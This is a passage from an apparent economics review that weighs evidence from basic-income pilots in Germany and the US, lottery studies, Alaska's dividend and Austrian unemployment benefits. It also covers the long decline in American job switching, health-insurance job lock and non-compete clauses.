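Bohmann and colleagues found that the payments had hardly any effect on recipients' satisfaction with their work in the first year, but in the last 18 months of payments, recipients were ahead of controls by about 0.24 standard deviations. Eighteen months after the final payment, they were still ahead by 0.22. On a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

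According to the website, satisfaction rose whether or not people had changed jobs, so the rise isn't good evidence that recipients had found jobs that suited them better, though supporters could read it that way. Recipients also slept better and spent more time with friends, which may have helped, as may their shorter hours. In this trial, cash seems to have made work more bearable without leading people to stop working.

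In the American trial, by contrast, recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

### How far the two trials disagree

The American trial found a fall in employment, but the German one did not. Bohmann and colleagues point to differences that might explain this. Only 58% of the American participants had a job at the start, compared with 94% of the Germans. The Americans lived in households of three people on average, and 22% were single mothers. A lone parent who spends much of her wage on childcare has a stronger reason to stop working for a while than a single person with no children.

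The German recipients saved more than a third of the money, while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs. A temporary payment should have a smaller income effect on people who spread it over many years, which may partly explain why the Germans kept working.

But the results may differ less than they seem to. The German interval for employment extends to a fall of 5.2 points, so it includes the American estimate of 3.9. Both trials also found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week. With 1,000 German recipients instead of 107, the same reduction in hours might well have been statistically significant.

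### What three years of payments leave out

Participants knew from the start that the payments would end. A worker might risk a new job with three years of payments to fall back on, but would be less likely to leave a secure job for lower-paid work they preferred, because they would have to live on the lower wage once the payments stopped. A lifelong payment could encourage more moves to preferred but lower-paid work, but its income effect would also be larger.

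The German results come from single people who had nobody else to consult or support when they thought about changing jobs. A couple with two careers and a child at school faces more obstacles, and cash may do less to remove them. But a family with one earner has more to lose if a job change fails, so the security of the payments could be worth more to them.

Both trials began during the pandemic. The American payments started in late 2020, when the federal government was also sending cash to most households, including those in the control group. Over the next two years, Americans quit their jobs at the highest rates since the government began its current series in 2000. When employers are that short of staff, people can find a new job quickly and may not need extra cash to risk a move. Cash might make more difference in today's market, where workers fear a long search if a new job doesn't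 work out. But employers are also hiring less, so workers willing to take that risk have fewer jobs to move to.

Neither trial was large enough to show how employers would respond to a national scheme or what effect the taxes to fund it would have. A tax on wages, for instance, would take part of any raise a worker got by switching jobs.

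## Other trials, lottery wins and public dividends

The trials in Germany and in Texas and Illinois followed people's working lives unusually closely, but many other schemes have paid people without requiring them to work. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 chose recipients at random and published results on employment. On average, these 30 paid about $600 a month for 19 months, which raised household income by about 40%.

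### Thirty pilots, two averages

Corinth and Mayhew work for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They report that the cash raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all 30 pilots, but lowered it by an average of 3.2 points in the four pilots with at least 500 recipients.

The first average, a rise of 0.8 points, gives a pilot with 110 recipients in Ithaca, New York, the same weight as one with 3,202 in Los Angeles. Weighting each result by its number of recipients produces a fall of 0.4 points instead. The first average also depends heavily on a pilot for homeless people in Denver, which found a rise of 20 points. Without that pilot, the average rise is 0.1 points.

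Small groups often produce extreme results by chance. Several pilots started with 110 recipients and 132 controls. If about half of each group has a job, chance alone can produce a gap of 13 percentage points between their employment rates. An average of 37% of participants dropped out of the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate a dropout rate. Losing that share of each group would increase the gap that chance can produce to about 16 points.

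Dropouts can also bias a result. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients and 100 controls, half of each group has a job, and the cash has no effect. Among recipients, 15 people with jobs and 22 without stop answering surveys, so 35 of the remaining 63 have jobs, or 56%. Among controls, 19 with jobs and 18 without drop out, so 31 of the remaining 63 have jobs, or 49%. The survey then shows a false employment gain of about 6 points.

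The larger pilots also have missing data. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its sample, though excluding it changes the larger pilots' average only from −3.2 to −3.0. The Compton pilot in California found a fall of 5 points that chance could explain, and no fall in hours. The trial in Texas and Illinois has the most complete data of the four and found a fall of about 4 points.

*Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (Landry, 2024) pooled four trials that met a stricter standard and found a smaller effect. For every 100 people who received cash, about one stopped working, and average hours fell by half an hour a week. Landry's employer, the Jain Family Institute, supports guaranteed income, but the choice of trials and the timing of the analysis explain the difference. Landry left out Los Angeles and included Baby's First Years, which paid $333 a month to new mothers and hardly changed their employment.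 The researchers in Texas and Illinois have since revised their estimated fall in labour-market participation from 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points, so the same calculation would now give a larger fall.

Together, the better trials suggest that payments of this size lead one to four in every hundred recipients to stop working. Neither review counts how many people changed employer. Landry looked for higher wages, which better job matches might produce, but found no evidence of them in any of the four trials.

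### The supporters' figures

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots to argue that cash strengthens employment. The organisation, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reports that full-time work rose substantially among participants in nearly 60% of the pilots with relevant findings. But most of the pilots ran while the American job market was recovering from the pandemic, when many people would have found work anyway.

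Two of its three leading examples have no control group. In Seattle, employment rose from 37% to 66% in ten months, according to the Workforce Development Council of Seattle-King County's *Reimagining Workforce Safety Net* (2024). The evaluation covered 102 recipients who also had career coaching, and only about half of them answered the final survey. In Saint Paul, Minnesota, employment among 150 parents of children born in 2020 rose from 49% to 63%. Flynn, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*, attribute part of the rise to the improving job market. Many parents also go back to work as a baby grows older.

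The third example, Ithaca, does have a control group. Recipients there were almost twice as likely as controls to work full time after a year. But a table in the Center for Guaranteed Income Research's Ithaca report gives the other kinds of work too:

| Main activity (% of group) | Recipients, start | Recipients, 12 months | Controls, start | Controls, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 21 | 31 | 24 | 16 |
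| Part-time or seasonal job | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 |
| Self-employed | 12 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Gig work | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Any paid work | 53 | 62 | 47 | 56 |

Paid work of all kinds rose by 9 points in both groups, so Corinth and Mayhew record an effect of zero. The cash might have helped people move from precarious self-employment into steady jobs, which would matter for job matching. The pattern at 12 months may instead have been a fluke, because the sample was small. Six months after the payments ended, self-employment among controls had dropped back to 8% and the gap in full-time work had shrunk to 2 points.

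Results from Durham, North Carolina, where the recipients had been in prison, are similarly split. The Center for Guaranteed Income Research found that recipients were significantly more likely than controls to keep full-time jobs, while Corinth and Mayhew estimated an effect of −3 points on paid work of any kind. Some pilots also count people who care for their families without pay as employed, which makes the results even harder to interpret.

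Supporters have better evidence from Stockton, California. SEED's *Key Finding*, a summary by the pilot's organisers, reports that full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in a year among people receiving $500 a month, and from 32% to 37% among controls. The 7-point difference is promising, but it could be due to chance in a pilot with 131 recipients. One recipient described quitting a job to pursue an internship and living on the payments until it came through. This fits search theory, in which insurance helps workers take risks, but one person's account cannot show how often it happens.

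The claim that cash leads to better jobs rests on weaker comparisons. In Seattle, 37% of people who started new jobs got a retirement plan, health insurance and life insurance, compared with 9% of those who stayed in an existing job. But people usually move because the new job is better, with or without a monthly payment, and these recipients had coaches helping them look. The evaluators would have needed to know what jobs similar people found without the cash to credit it for the difference.

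### The American experiments of the 1970s

Governments had tested a guaranteed income long before these pilots. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, summarised four American experiments that began between 1968 and 1971 in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. Most families received payments for three years, and some in Seattle and Denver for five. Payments fell by 30 to 70 cents for each extra dollar earned, so the experiments tested the substitution effect as well as the income effect.

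In pooled estimates, husbands worked 5% to 7% less, wives 17% to 21% less and single mothers 7% to 13% less. In each group, that was roughly 80 to 120 hours a year, or about two hours a week. The percentage is larger for wives because they worked fewer hours to begin with. The fall in hours is close to that in Texas and Illinois, where the payments did not shrink as people earned more. Munnell notes in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that the experiments implied a much weaker response to a guaranteed income than most studies without random assignment had suggested.

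The data have serious flaws. According to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024), the New Jersey experiment shrank from 1,216 people to 983 and the rural one from 809 to 729. Participants also reported their own earnings, and recipients had a motive to understate them because lower earnings brought a bigger payment. When researchers checked employers' reports in Seattle and Denver, they found smaller falls in work for several groups than the participants' own reports had shown.

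Riddell and Riddell (2024), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle. In Denver, and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, they found that single parents previously on welfare worked more after joining the scheme. Traditional welfare had given them less incentive to earn. The effect of a guaranteed income therefore depends on what it replaces, and modern pilots, which add cash to existing benefits, cannot show the effect of replacing those benefits.

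The effects may also outlast the payments. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, traced families from Seattle and Denver through government records four decades later. Adults who had received payments earned about $1,800 a year less on average after the experiment ended, mostly because of lower earnings in their fifties, which suggests that they retired earlier. The failed random assignment in Seattle weakens this result. If the result holds, studies that end with the payments underestimate the loss in earnings.

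The main results of these experiments concern hours and earnings, so they provide little evidence on whether recipients moved to employers who suited them better. Much of the fall in work came from longer spells without a job, as in Texas and Illinois. Longer spells give people time for a more careful search, but they are equally consistent with people enjoying the time off.

### Finland, Ireland and Kenya

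Finland's trial came closest to a pure test of removing the link between income and job search. In 2017 and 2018, the government gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same value. They no longer had to look for work to receive it, and they kept all of it if they found a job. Recipients therefore had about as much money as before while unemployed, but gained more by working.

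Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated that recipients who took a full-time job would lose a share of their pay to taxes and reduced benefits that was 23 percentage points smaller than for others. Even so, recipients worked about as many days as the control group in the first year. They worked about six days more in the second year, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules on ordinary benefits, which makes that difference harder to interpret.

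Participants in Finland's basic income experiment did not give up on work when the job-search requirement was dropped, and better incentives drew few of them into jobs. These results weaken both the case for work conditions and the claim that benefits keep people idle. Everyone in the experiment started out unemployed, so it could not test whether a basic income helps people leave one employer for another.

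Ireland's payment to artists shows more clearly which work people drop and which they take up. From 2022, the government paid €325 a week for three years to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. It followed 1,000 others as controls. An early official assessment found that recipients spent about eight more hours a week on creative work than controls did. In a cost-benefit analysis for the government, the consultancy Alma Economics (2025) estimated that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500, while income from other work fell by about €280.

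This is the change that supporters of basic income hope for, with less time spent waiting tables and more spent painting. A scheme for artists in New York State had a similar result, with recipients spending nearly four hours a week more on their art than non-participants, according to the Economic Security Project. But artists are unusual because they already know what they would rather do and can do more of it without an employer's permission, and many take other jobs only to pay the rent. A warehouse worker who would like to be a nurse needs a training place and a licence as well as the money.

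The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Adults in a second group of villages received the same daily amount for two years, and those in a third group received about $500 at once. *Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares all three groups with 100 villages that received nothing. After about two years, people in the villages with the 12-year promise were working as much as those in the villages that received nothing, but they had shifted from wage work towards self-employment. Their villages also had more small businesses, mostly outside farming.

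The promise of future payments seems to have mattered. By then, the two-year and 12-year groups had received the same amount, but the two-year payments did much less to expand business. The lump sums expanded it about as much as the 12-year payments. People who expect ten more years of income can risk their savings on a market stall, while a $500 lump sum lets them buy the stock immediately. A pilot that pays small amounts for a year or two may therefore understate how much people would switch occupations under a permanent scheme.

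It is less clear how much of this carries over to rich countries. Where steady jobs are scarce, starting a business is often the best alternative to casual labour. In Texas and Illinois, by contrast, $1,000 a month made people more interested in starting a business but no more likely to start one.

### Lotteries and public dividends

Trials of basic income rarely last more than a few years, but a large lottery prize makes the winner richer for life. How much a player wins depends on luck, so researchers can compare players who won a lot with otherwise similar players who won little or had not won yet. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish players in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) studied American players in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned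 Income*.

Some governments make payments to all or most of their residents. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska, which shares its oil revenue with residents, with a weighted combination of other states. *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) examines the monthly payments that Iran began making to most of its population in late 2010, when it cut subsidies on fuel and bread.

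| Income | Size and duration | Effect on work | Changes of employer, occupation or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish lotteries | One-off prizes, some above 1 million kronor (about $140,000) | Winner's yearly earnings fall by about 1.1% of the prize, for ten years or more | No clear rise in changes of employer, occupation or industry |
| American lotteries | One-off prizes, many of them large | Household earnings fall by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of yearly income | More moves between places, but not systematically to better areas |
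| Alaska dividend | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year per resident, since 1982 | No change in employment; part-time work 1.8 points higher | Not measured |
| Iranian transfers | At first about 29% of median household income, paid monthly | No overall fall in hours or participation | Not measured |

The lottery studies suggest that permanent income would reduce work more than most pilots do. After a $100,000 prize, a Swedish winner earns about $1,100 a year less and an American household about $2,300 less, partly because the American figure includes the winner's partner. These are sizeable responses, since $100,000 spread over a lifetime is only a few thousand dollars a year. American winners' households cut their earnings by about 50 cents for each dollar of that yearly income, compared with 29 cents per dollar in the Texas and Illinois pilot. Among the American winners, though, poorer households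 cut their earnings by less than richer ones.

The Swedish results are also some of the best evidence on job switching. Winners mostly worked fewer hours, and showed no obvious tendency to change employers or occupations. If lack of money had been keeping many of them in jobs that didn't suit them, large prizes should have let them leave. But Sweden, like Germany, has generous public benefits, so these workers may have had little to fear from changing jobs even before they won.

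American lottery winners moved house more often. Golosov and colleagues concluded that obstacles other than money must explain much of why people do not move to places with better opportunities. In the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients also moved to other local labour markets but did not end up in better ones.

Alaska's dividend differs from a lottery prize because the whole state receives it. Residents spend much of the money locally, and Jones and Marinescu think the extra demand for workers offsets any tendency to work less. A pilot that pays a few hundred people is too small to show that effect. However, the dividend comes from oil wealth. A tax-funded national scheme would move spending power from some people to others, so it would not boost demand in the same way.

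The dividend is also too small to replace a wage, and researchers disagree about its effect on work. Feinberg and Kuehn, whom Corinth and Mayhew cite, estimated that a 10% rise in income from the dividend and similar sources reduced work by about 1.4% to 1.8%, depending on sex and marital status. Because of the residence rule, an Alaskan who takes a better job in Seattle gives up the payment, so the dividend makes it easier to leave an employer but harder to leave the state.

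The Iranian payments were much larger relative to income, yet there was no general fall in work. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei even found that work increased among women and self-employed men, who may have put the cash into small businesses. But the payments partly made up for a steep rise in the price of fuel and bread, so families gained less than the transfers alone suggest. The amount also stayed fixed in rials while inflation ran high, so within a few years it was worth far less. Iran's experience shows that a large universal payment need not cause a widespread fall in work, but it doesn't show how a payment that kept its value would affect work.

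On a smaller scale, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members a share of its casino profits. Akee and colleagues, whom Corinth and Mayhew also cite, found no effect on whether parents worked.

### Pandemic payments and the wave of quits

Between March 2020 and March 2021, the US government approved three payments to most adults, of $1,200, $600 and $1,400. It also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until July 2020 and, after a gap, $300 a week until September 2021. By late 2021, about 3% of employees were quitting each month, compared with about 2.3% before the pandemic. Many people saw this as proof that workers with savings quit bad jobs.

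The timing only loosely fits that explanation. Quits stayed near their peak well into 2022, long after the last payment, although many households still had savings from the payments and from months of spending less. In early 2022 there were also almost two vacancies for every unemployed person, so even workers without savings could quit fairly safely.

Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that young workers without a degree became much more willing to leave low-paying employers for better-paying ones. Wages at the bottom rose most in states where employers were competing hardest for workers. This supports the view that easier switching raises pay, and suggests that vacancies drove much of the switching, though the payments may have made people more willing to take new jobs. Nearly everyone received the payments at once, so there is no comparison group to show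 how many would have quit without them.

The extra unemployment benefits are an even less likely cause of the quits, because workers who resigned usually could not claim them. The benefits could have kept some people out of work for longer, and Corinth and Mayhew cite evidence that they slowed the recovery in employment.

A temporary increase in the child tax credit in 2021 provides a cleaner test of the effect of extra cash. Parents received up to $3,600 for a child under six and $3,000 for an older one. Lippold and Łuczywek (2023), in *Estimating Income Effects on Earnings Using the 2021 Child Tax Credit Expansion*, used tax records to compare parents on either side of this age cutoff. They estimate that 10% more income reduced employment by 3.4% among parents of young children and by 5% among those on low incomes. The four largest pilots imply an average reduction of about 1.8%. Parents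 of young children may have had stronger reasons than most to stay at home in 2021, when schools and nurseries were still closing at short notice. The estimates do not show whether parents used the money to find different work.

### Do longer benefits lead to better jobs?

Unemployment benefits provide a sharper test of one part of search theory than most cash pilots do. If money lets people wait for a job that suits them, those who receive more should search longer and then earn more or stay longer in the job they take.

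*Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (Card, Chetty and Weber, 2007) compares workers just above and just below two Austrian eligibility cut-offs. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Under the first cut-off, workers who lost a job after at least three years with the firm received a lump sum worth two months' pay, while those with slightly less service got nothing. The second, based on employment over the previous five years, gave some people 30 weeks of unemployment benefit instead of 20.

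The lump sum lowered the rate at which people found jobs by about 8% to 12%. Recipients kept the money even if they started work the next day, so the drop came from having cash, much as it would with a guaranteed income. The longer benefits lowered the rate by 5% to 9%. Both gave people more time to search or rest, but neither led them to earn more or stay longer in their next jobs.

*Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (Nekoei and Weber, 2017) compared people in Austria aged 40 or over, who could claim benefits for 39 weeks, with slightly younger people, who could claim for 30. The longer entitlement kept people out of work for about two extra days on average and raised their starting pay by 0.5%. For someone earning €2,000 a month, that is €10 more a month, which would make up for two days without wages in about 13 months. If the higher pay lasts longer than that,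 the person comes out ahead.

Nekoei and Weber attribute the mixed findings to two opposing effects. Longer benefits let people turn down poor offers, which raises their eventual pay. But time out of work can lower pay, because skills fade and employers become wary of long gaps. *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2016) found that the second effect was larger in Germany, where each extra month out of work reduced pay by about 0.8%.

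These studies measure job quality mainly by pay and by how long the next job lasts. A worker who waits for a shorter commute or a kinder manager may be better off on the same wage, but payroll records would not show it. In Texas and Illinois, however, answers to detailed questions about working conditions showed no such improvement either.

All the workers in the Austrian and German studies had already lost their jobs. An employed person with savings as a cushion can look for another job without a growing gap on their CV, and so may avoid the second force altogether. Evidence about the unemployed is therefore more useful for judging how long people search than whether cash encourages them to move directly from one employer to another.

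### What people say they would do

Surveys suggest that few people would give up work for a basic income. When the polling company Dalia Research surveyed about 10,000 Europeans in 2016, only 4% said they would stop working. Vivalt and colleagues found a similar fall in labour-market participation, 3.9 percentage points, in Texas and Illinois. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the poll described a lasting income that would cover basic needs, while the Americans knew their $1,000 a month would end after three years. But both results fit the wider evidence that most recipients carry on working.

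When asked about larger sums, people predict bigger changes to their working lives, and may predict them less accurately. In 2013, Gallup asked American workers what they would do if they won $10 million. About 44% said they would keep their current job, 24% said they would take a different one, and most of the rest said they would stop working. Furåker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, surveyed Swedish lottery winners and found that only about 12% had stopped working. Most of their prizes were far below $10 million, which accounts for some of the difference.

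The gap between intention and behaviour looks widest for changing jobs. Cesarini and colleagues saw no noticeable rise in job changes among Swedish lottery winners, although a large windfall should produce one if a quarter of workers would switch when money was no object. In the German trial, recipients applied for fewer jobs than controls did. Poll respondents can imagine any job they like, but a worker with a windfall still has to find a vacancy, persuade the employer and leave colleagues behind.

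Recipients' accounts of what the money did for them need similar care. In Seattle, 80% of participants credited the payments with helping them get new jobs, and in Arlington, Virginia, 85% said the cash let them pursue qualifications and better jobs. Some are surely right, but a person who finds work while receiving $500 a month cannot know what would have happened without it. In Arlington, median earnings rose by 36% among recipients and by 9% in the control group, so some of the recipients' improvement would probably have come without the cash.

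## What happened when obstacles to changing jobs rose or fell

Cash trials change how much money people have but leave the other obstacles to changing jobs in place. Insurance rules, employment contracts and licensing laws have changed over the past few decades, giving researchers a series of natural experiments. Over the same period, Americans overall changed jobs less and less often.

### A forty-year decline

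Davis and Haltiwanger (2014) found in *Labor Market Fluidity and Economic Performance* that job reallocation fell by more than a quarter after 1990, and that worker reallocation, which counts people moving into and out of jobs, fell by the same measure after 2000. In *Understanding Declining Fluidity in the U.S. Labor Market*, Molloy, Smith and colleagues (2016) built an index from eight measures, including job-to-job transitions, job creation and moves between states. They traced the decline to the early 1980s or before, so online recruitment and other changes of the 1990s can't have started it.

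Other studies looked only at job-to-job transitions. Gittleman (2019), in *Declining labor turnover in the United States*, used a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Baksy, Caratelli and Engbom (2024), in *The Long-term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, estimated that the rate at which people move to better-paid jobs halved between 1979 and 2023. Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) revised that work under the same title and estimated how often workers receive better-paying offers.

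| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Index of eight measures (Molloy and colleagues) | Early 1980s to 2010s | Down 10% to 15% |
| Workers who had recently changed employer (Gittleman) | 1988 to 2013 | From 16.8% to 10.7% |
| Workers changing employer each month (San Francisco Fed) | 1997 to 2013 | From nearly 3% to about 2% |
| Better-paying offers to people in work (Engbom and colleagues) | 1982–91 to 2012–21 | Down 51% |

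The last figure is the largest and the least direct. The main household survey did not track moves between employers before 1994, so Engbom and colleagues inferred them from pay. People hired from outside work tend to start near the bottom of the pay range and climb by accepting better offers. The more they climb, the further the pay of all workers pulls ahead of the pay of new starters. In the model, if a share *F* of starting jobs pay less than some wage, the share of all workers earning less than that wage is

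*F* / (1 + κ(1 − *F*))

where κ is the average number of outside offers a worker gets before a layoff or some other setback sends them back down. Take the wage that half of starting jobs fall below. If κ is 3, only 20% of all workers earn less than that. If κ is 1, 33% do. The gap between starters and everyone else has narrowed since the 1980s, which implies a lower κ.

Anything else that narrowed the gap would look like a loss of offers, so Engbom and colleagues checked their model against two surveys that followed young people through their careers. The share changing employer in a given month fell from 2.2% to 1.8% between the two generations, and the average pay gain from moving fell from about 10% to 8%. Moves fell by much less than 51%, but the two figures can be reconciled because many people move for reasons other than pay, and workers stuck in poorly paid jobs accept more of the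 few offers they get.

Quits have recently recovered part of the way from a low level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 320,000 more quits in October 2026 than a year earlier, and 324,000 fewer layoffs. But the quit rate, at 2.1%, is still below its level just before the pandemic. Growing private workplaces added jobs equal to about 8% of employment each quarter in the late 1990s, compared with 5.9% at the end of 2025.

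### Why Americans move less

Older workers change jobs less, and the workforce has aged. In Gittleman's survey, the share of workers aged 45 or over rose from 30% to 50%, which alone accounts for about 57% of the decline in job changing. Molloy and colleagues attribute no more than half of the decline to age, sex and marital status combined. The San Francisco Fed's 2016 letter is consistent with both estimates. If every age group had kept changing jobs at its 1997 rate, the overall rate would still have dropped to 2.4% by 2013.

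Young people themselves change jobs less often than they used to, which ageing can't explain. Among workers under 21, the share changing jobs each month fell from about 6% to 4% between 1997 and 2012. According to the letter, under-25s made up 12% of the people in continuous work but accounted for 70% of the decline, while workers over 25 changed jobs about as often as they had 20 years before.

This comparison is less reassuring for most of the workforce than it sounds, because it begins in 1997, when the decline was already at least 15 years old, and counts every move, including moves to worse-paid jobs. Engbom and colleagues found that better-paying offers had become rarer across sexes, races and education levels, and had fallen especially steeply among the young. In *What explains the broken rungs on the US job ladder*, Engbom told the Minneapolis Fed that new entrants had seen "a complete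 collapse of the job ladder".

There is little evidence for a more encouraging explanation, that people change jobs less because they find the right one sooner. Molloy and colleagues tested this idea on three generations of young men. Better matches should raise either starting pay or the reward for staying with an employer. Adjusted starting pay rose by about a tenth between the first generation and the second, then returned to its original level, and the reward for staying was negligible throughout. Weaker bargaining power could have hidden some improvement in matching. But well-matched workers should also turn down more job offers, and Baksy and colleagues estimated that people in work had become slightly more likely to accept one.

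Regulation is often blamed for the fall in fluidity, and Davis and Haltiwanger thought that policy had contributed. Molloy and colleagues found little evidence that regulation was a cause. Fluidity fell no more in states with strict rules on building homes, and they found no evidence that the spread of occupational licences had contributed. They also cite research showing that job creation and destruction were no lower in heavily regulated industries. However, comparisons between states would miss a national cause, such as the tax break that encourages employers everywhere to provide health insurance.

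Engbom and colleagues blame large employers and non-compete clauses for the decline in moves to better jobs. Unemployed people's chances of getting a job fell only modestly, which suggests that a general drop in demand for workers was not the cause. Mortgages and working spouses do not seem to be responsible either, because renters and people without a full-time working spouse had the larger declines. The decline was also larger in states where workplaces had grown most and where more workers now have non-compete clauses. From these patterns, Engbom and colleagues calculate that the two factors could explain about 60% of the fall in how effectively employed people search for better jobs.

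Non-compete clauses account for roughly three-quarters of that 60%, but the evidence for this part is weaker. No historical figures exist, so the calculation uses the share of workers with a clause in 2022–24 as a proxy for forty years of growth. The margin of error is so wide that the clauses could explain none of the fall or nearly all of it. A state can also have big workplaces and still have plenty of employers for workers to choose from.

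Whatever its cause, the decline in job switching seems to have lowered pay even for people who stayed in their jobs. In the 1980s and 1990s, workers' pay reflected the best job market since they were hired, presumably because they could use other offers to win raises. In one survey that Molloy and colleagues used, each percentage point that unemployment had dipped since a worker was hired went with about 4% higher pay in the 1980s and 6% in the 1990s. This link disappeared in the 2000s. Engbom and colleagues estimate that the decline in workers' moves to better-paying jobs has reduced real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points a year, two-thirds of it because employers facing less competition for workers offered lower pay. Other assumptions in their model give estimates from 0.19 to 0.71 points.

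### Health insurance and job lock

Maese's *One in Four U.S. Employees Locked in Jobs for Health Insurance* reports a Gallup survey in which 24% of American workers said they were staying in a job they wanted to leave because they feared losing their health insurance, up from 16% in 2021. Some of them would probably stay anyway, so economists compare people who differ in how much they need their employer's insurance.

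Brigitte Madrian's 1994 study is the classic attempt to measure job lock, which is when workers stay in a job to keep its health insurance. Among married men insured through their jobs, she compared the quit rates of those who were also covered by their wives' policies and those who had no other cover. Men covered by their wives' policies might be readier to quit for other reasons, so she made the same comparison among men whose jobs provided no insurance and subtracted that difference from the first. She estimated that job lock cut voluntary departures by a quarter, from 16% a year to 12%.

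The subtraction works only if having a wife with a policy goes along with the same other differences in both groups, which may not be true. A man who plans to start a business may wait until his wife has found a job with benefits, and jobs without insurance often have high turnover for other reasons. *Health Insurance Provision and Labor Market Efficiency in the United States* (Holtz-Eakin, 1994) found little evidence of job lock. *The Impact of Employer-Provided Health Insurance on Dynamic Employment Transitions* found no evidence of it among married men and an effect of 10% to 15% among unmarried men.

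Changes in the law avoid some of these problems, because workers don't choose them. Several states began requiring employers to let departing workers keep their insurance for a time if they paid for it. The Incidental Economist's *Job lock* reports that these laws raised turnover by 10%. The true effect of job lock could be larger, since few people between jobs can afford the full premium. *Health Insurance, Labor Supply, and Job Mobility* (Gruber and Madrian, 2002), a review of the research, concludes that insurance matters for job mobility but that the overall loss of welfare is probably modest.

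Public insurance weakens the tie to an employer more thoroughly. In *Beyond Job Lock*, Farooq and Kugler (2016) compared states with different income limits for Medicaid. Having a high limit rather than a low one raised moves between occupations by 7.6% and between industries by 7.8%. People moved towards better-paid occupations where jobs were also more likely to end, as search theory predicts when insurance makes a risk easier to bear.

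The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped insurers from refusing people with existing illnesses or charging them more. *Labor mobility and the Affordable Care Act* (Connolly, Hampton and Lenhart, 2023) found that men with chronic conditions became more likely to start a new job. Women with such conditions became 5 percentage points less likely to work, presumably because some had been working for the insurance.

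Evidence on pay is thinner and less encouraging. *The Effects of Medicaid Expansion on Labor Market Outcomes*, which compares counties on either side of state borders, found no effect on wages. Employment fell by 1.3% after a year and recovered within two. The 2010 act also let children stay on a parent's policy until 26, which gave parents a new reason not to change jobs. *Parental Job Lock* summarises one study which found that an extra year of such cover made parents 7.7% more likely to stay in their jobs, and another which found that the rule lowered parents' pay by about $2,600 a year. Employers may have cut pay to offset the cost of the cover, or because parents had become less likely to leave.

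Researchers disagree about whether employment rises when the state takes insurance away. In 2005 Tennessee removed about 160,000 adults from Medicaid. An early study compared Tennessee with other Southern states and found that employment rose, especially in jobs with insurance. But *Chronicling the Loss of Public Health Insurance* follows the people who lost cover and finds no rise in employment, though nearly half of them were still uninsured several years later. The second method is more convincing, because a state's average can change for many reasons. Its result also matches that of Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid places, which according to EconoFact had no detectable effect on employment or earnings, though the lottery took place in a deep recession.

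Medicaid can also create a lock, because a raise can push a household over the income limit. Li (2025) found that childless adults held down their earnings in their lowest-paid month by about $700 to qualify. During the pandemic, Congress in effect stopped states from removing people whose income rose. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Coverage-Loss Risk and Labor Supply*, estimates that while this rule was in force, people who had been on Medicaid in 2019 increased their work by 4.6 hours a week more than similar people who had not. Their employment rate also rose by 7 percentage points more.

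Those effects are very large, and part of them may be ordinary recovery, since people are often on Medicaid because of a temporary setback. Mukhopadhyay found no sign of different trends before the policy, which is some evidence against this, but the job market of 2022 was also unusually good for low-paid workers. The study measures work, not changes of employer.

The protection has since ended. States removed more than 25 million people from Medicaid between April 2023 and mid-2025, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *States Shaped Who Stayed on Medicaid After COVID*. The University of Michigan's *As Medicaid work requirements loom, study finds links between coverage, better health* explains that by January 2027, the 40 states that expanded Medicaid must start requiring many adults to prove that they are working or have a valid reason not to. Extra subsidies for private policies have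 also expired. CBS News spoke to a Tennessee couple whose premium was due to rise from $250 a month to $2,500. The husband gave up his handyman business to look for a job with insurance. His decision fits the theory of job lock, though one household proves little about the country.

### Non-compete clauses

About 13% of American workers say they have a non-compete clause. Oregon banned them for most hourly and low-paid workers in 2008, when about 14% of that group had one. Lipsitz and Starr, cited by Engbom and colleagues, found that job-to-job moves then rose by 12% to 18%.

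Hourly pay rose by an average of 2% to 3% for all hourly workers in Oregon. If the whole gain had gone to the 14% with a noncompete clause, their pay would have risen by 14% to 21%. That estimate is probably too high, because easier switching can also raise pay for workers without a clause. Lipsitz and Starr also found that more workers moved onto salaries and that hours did not change.

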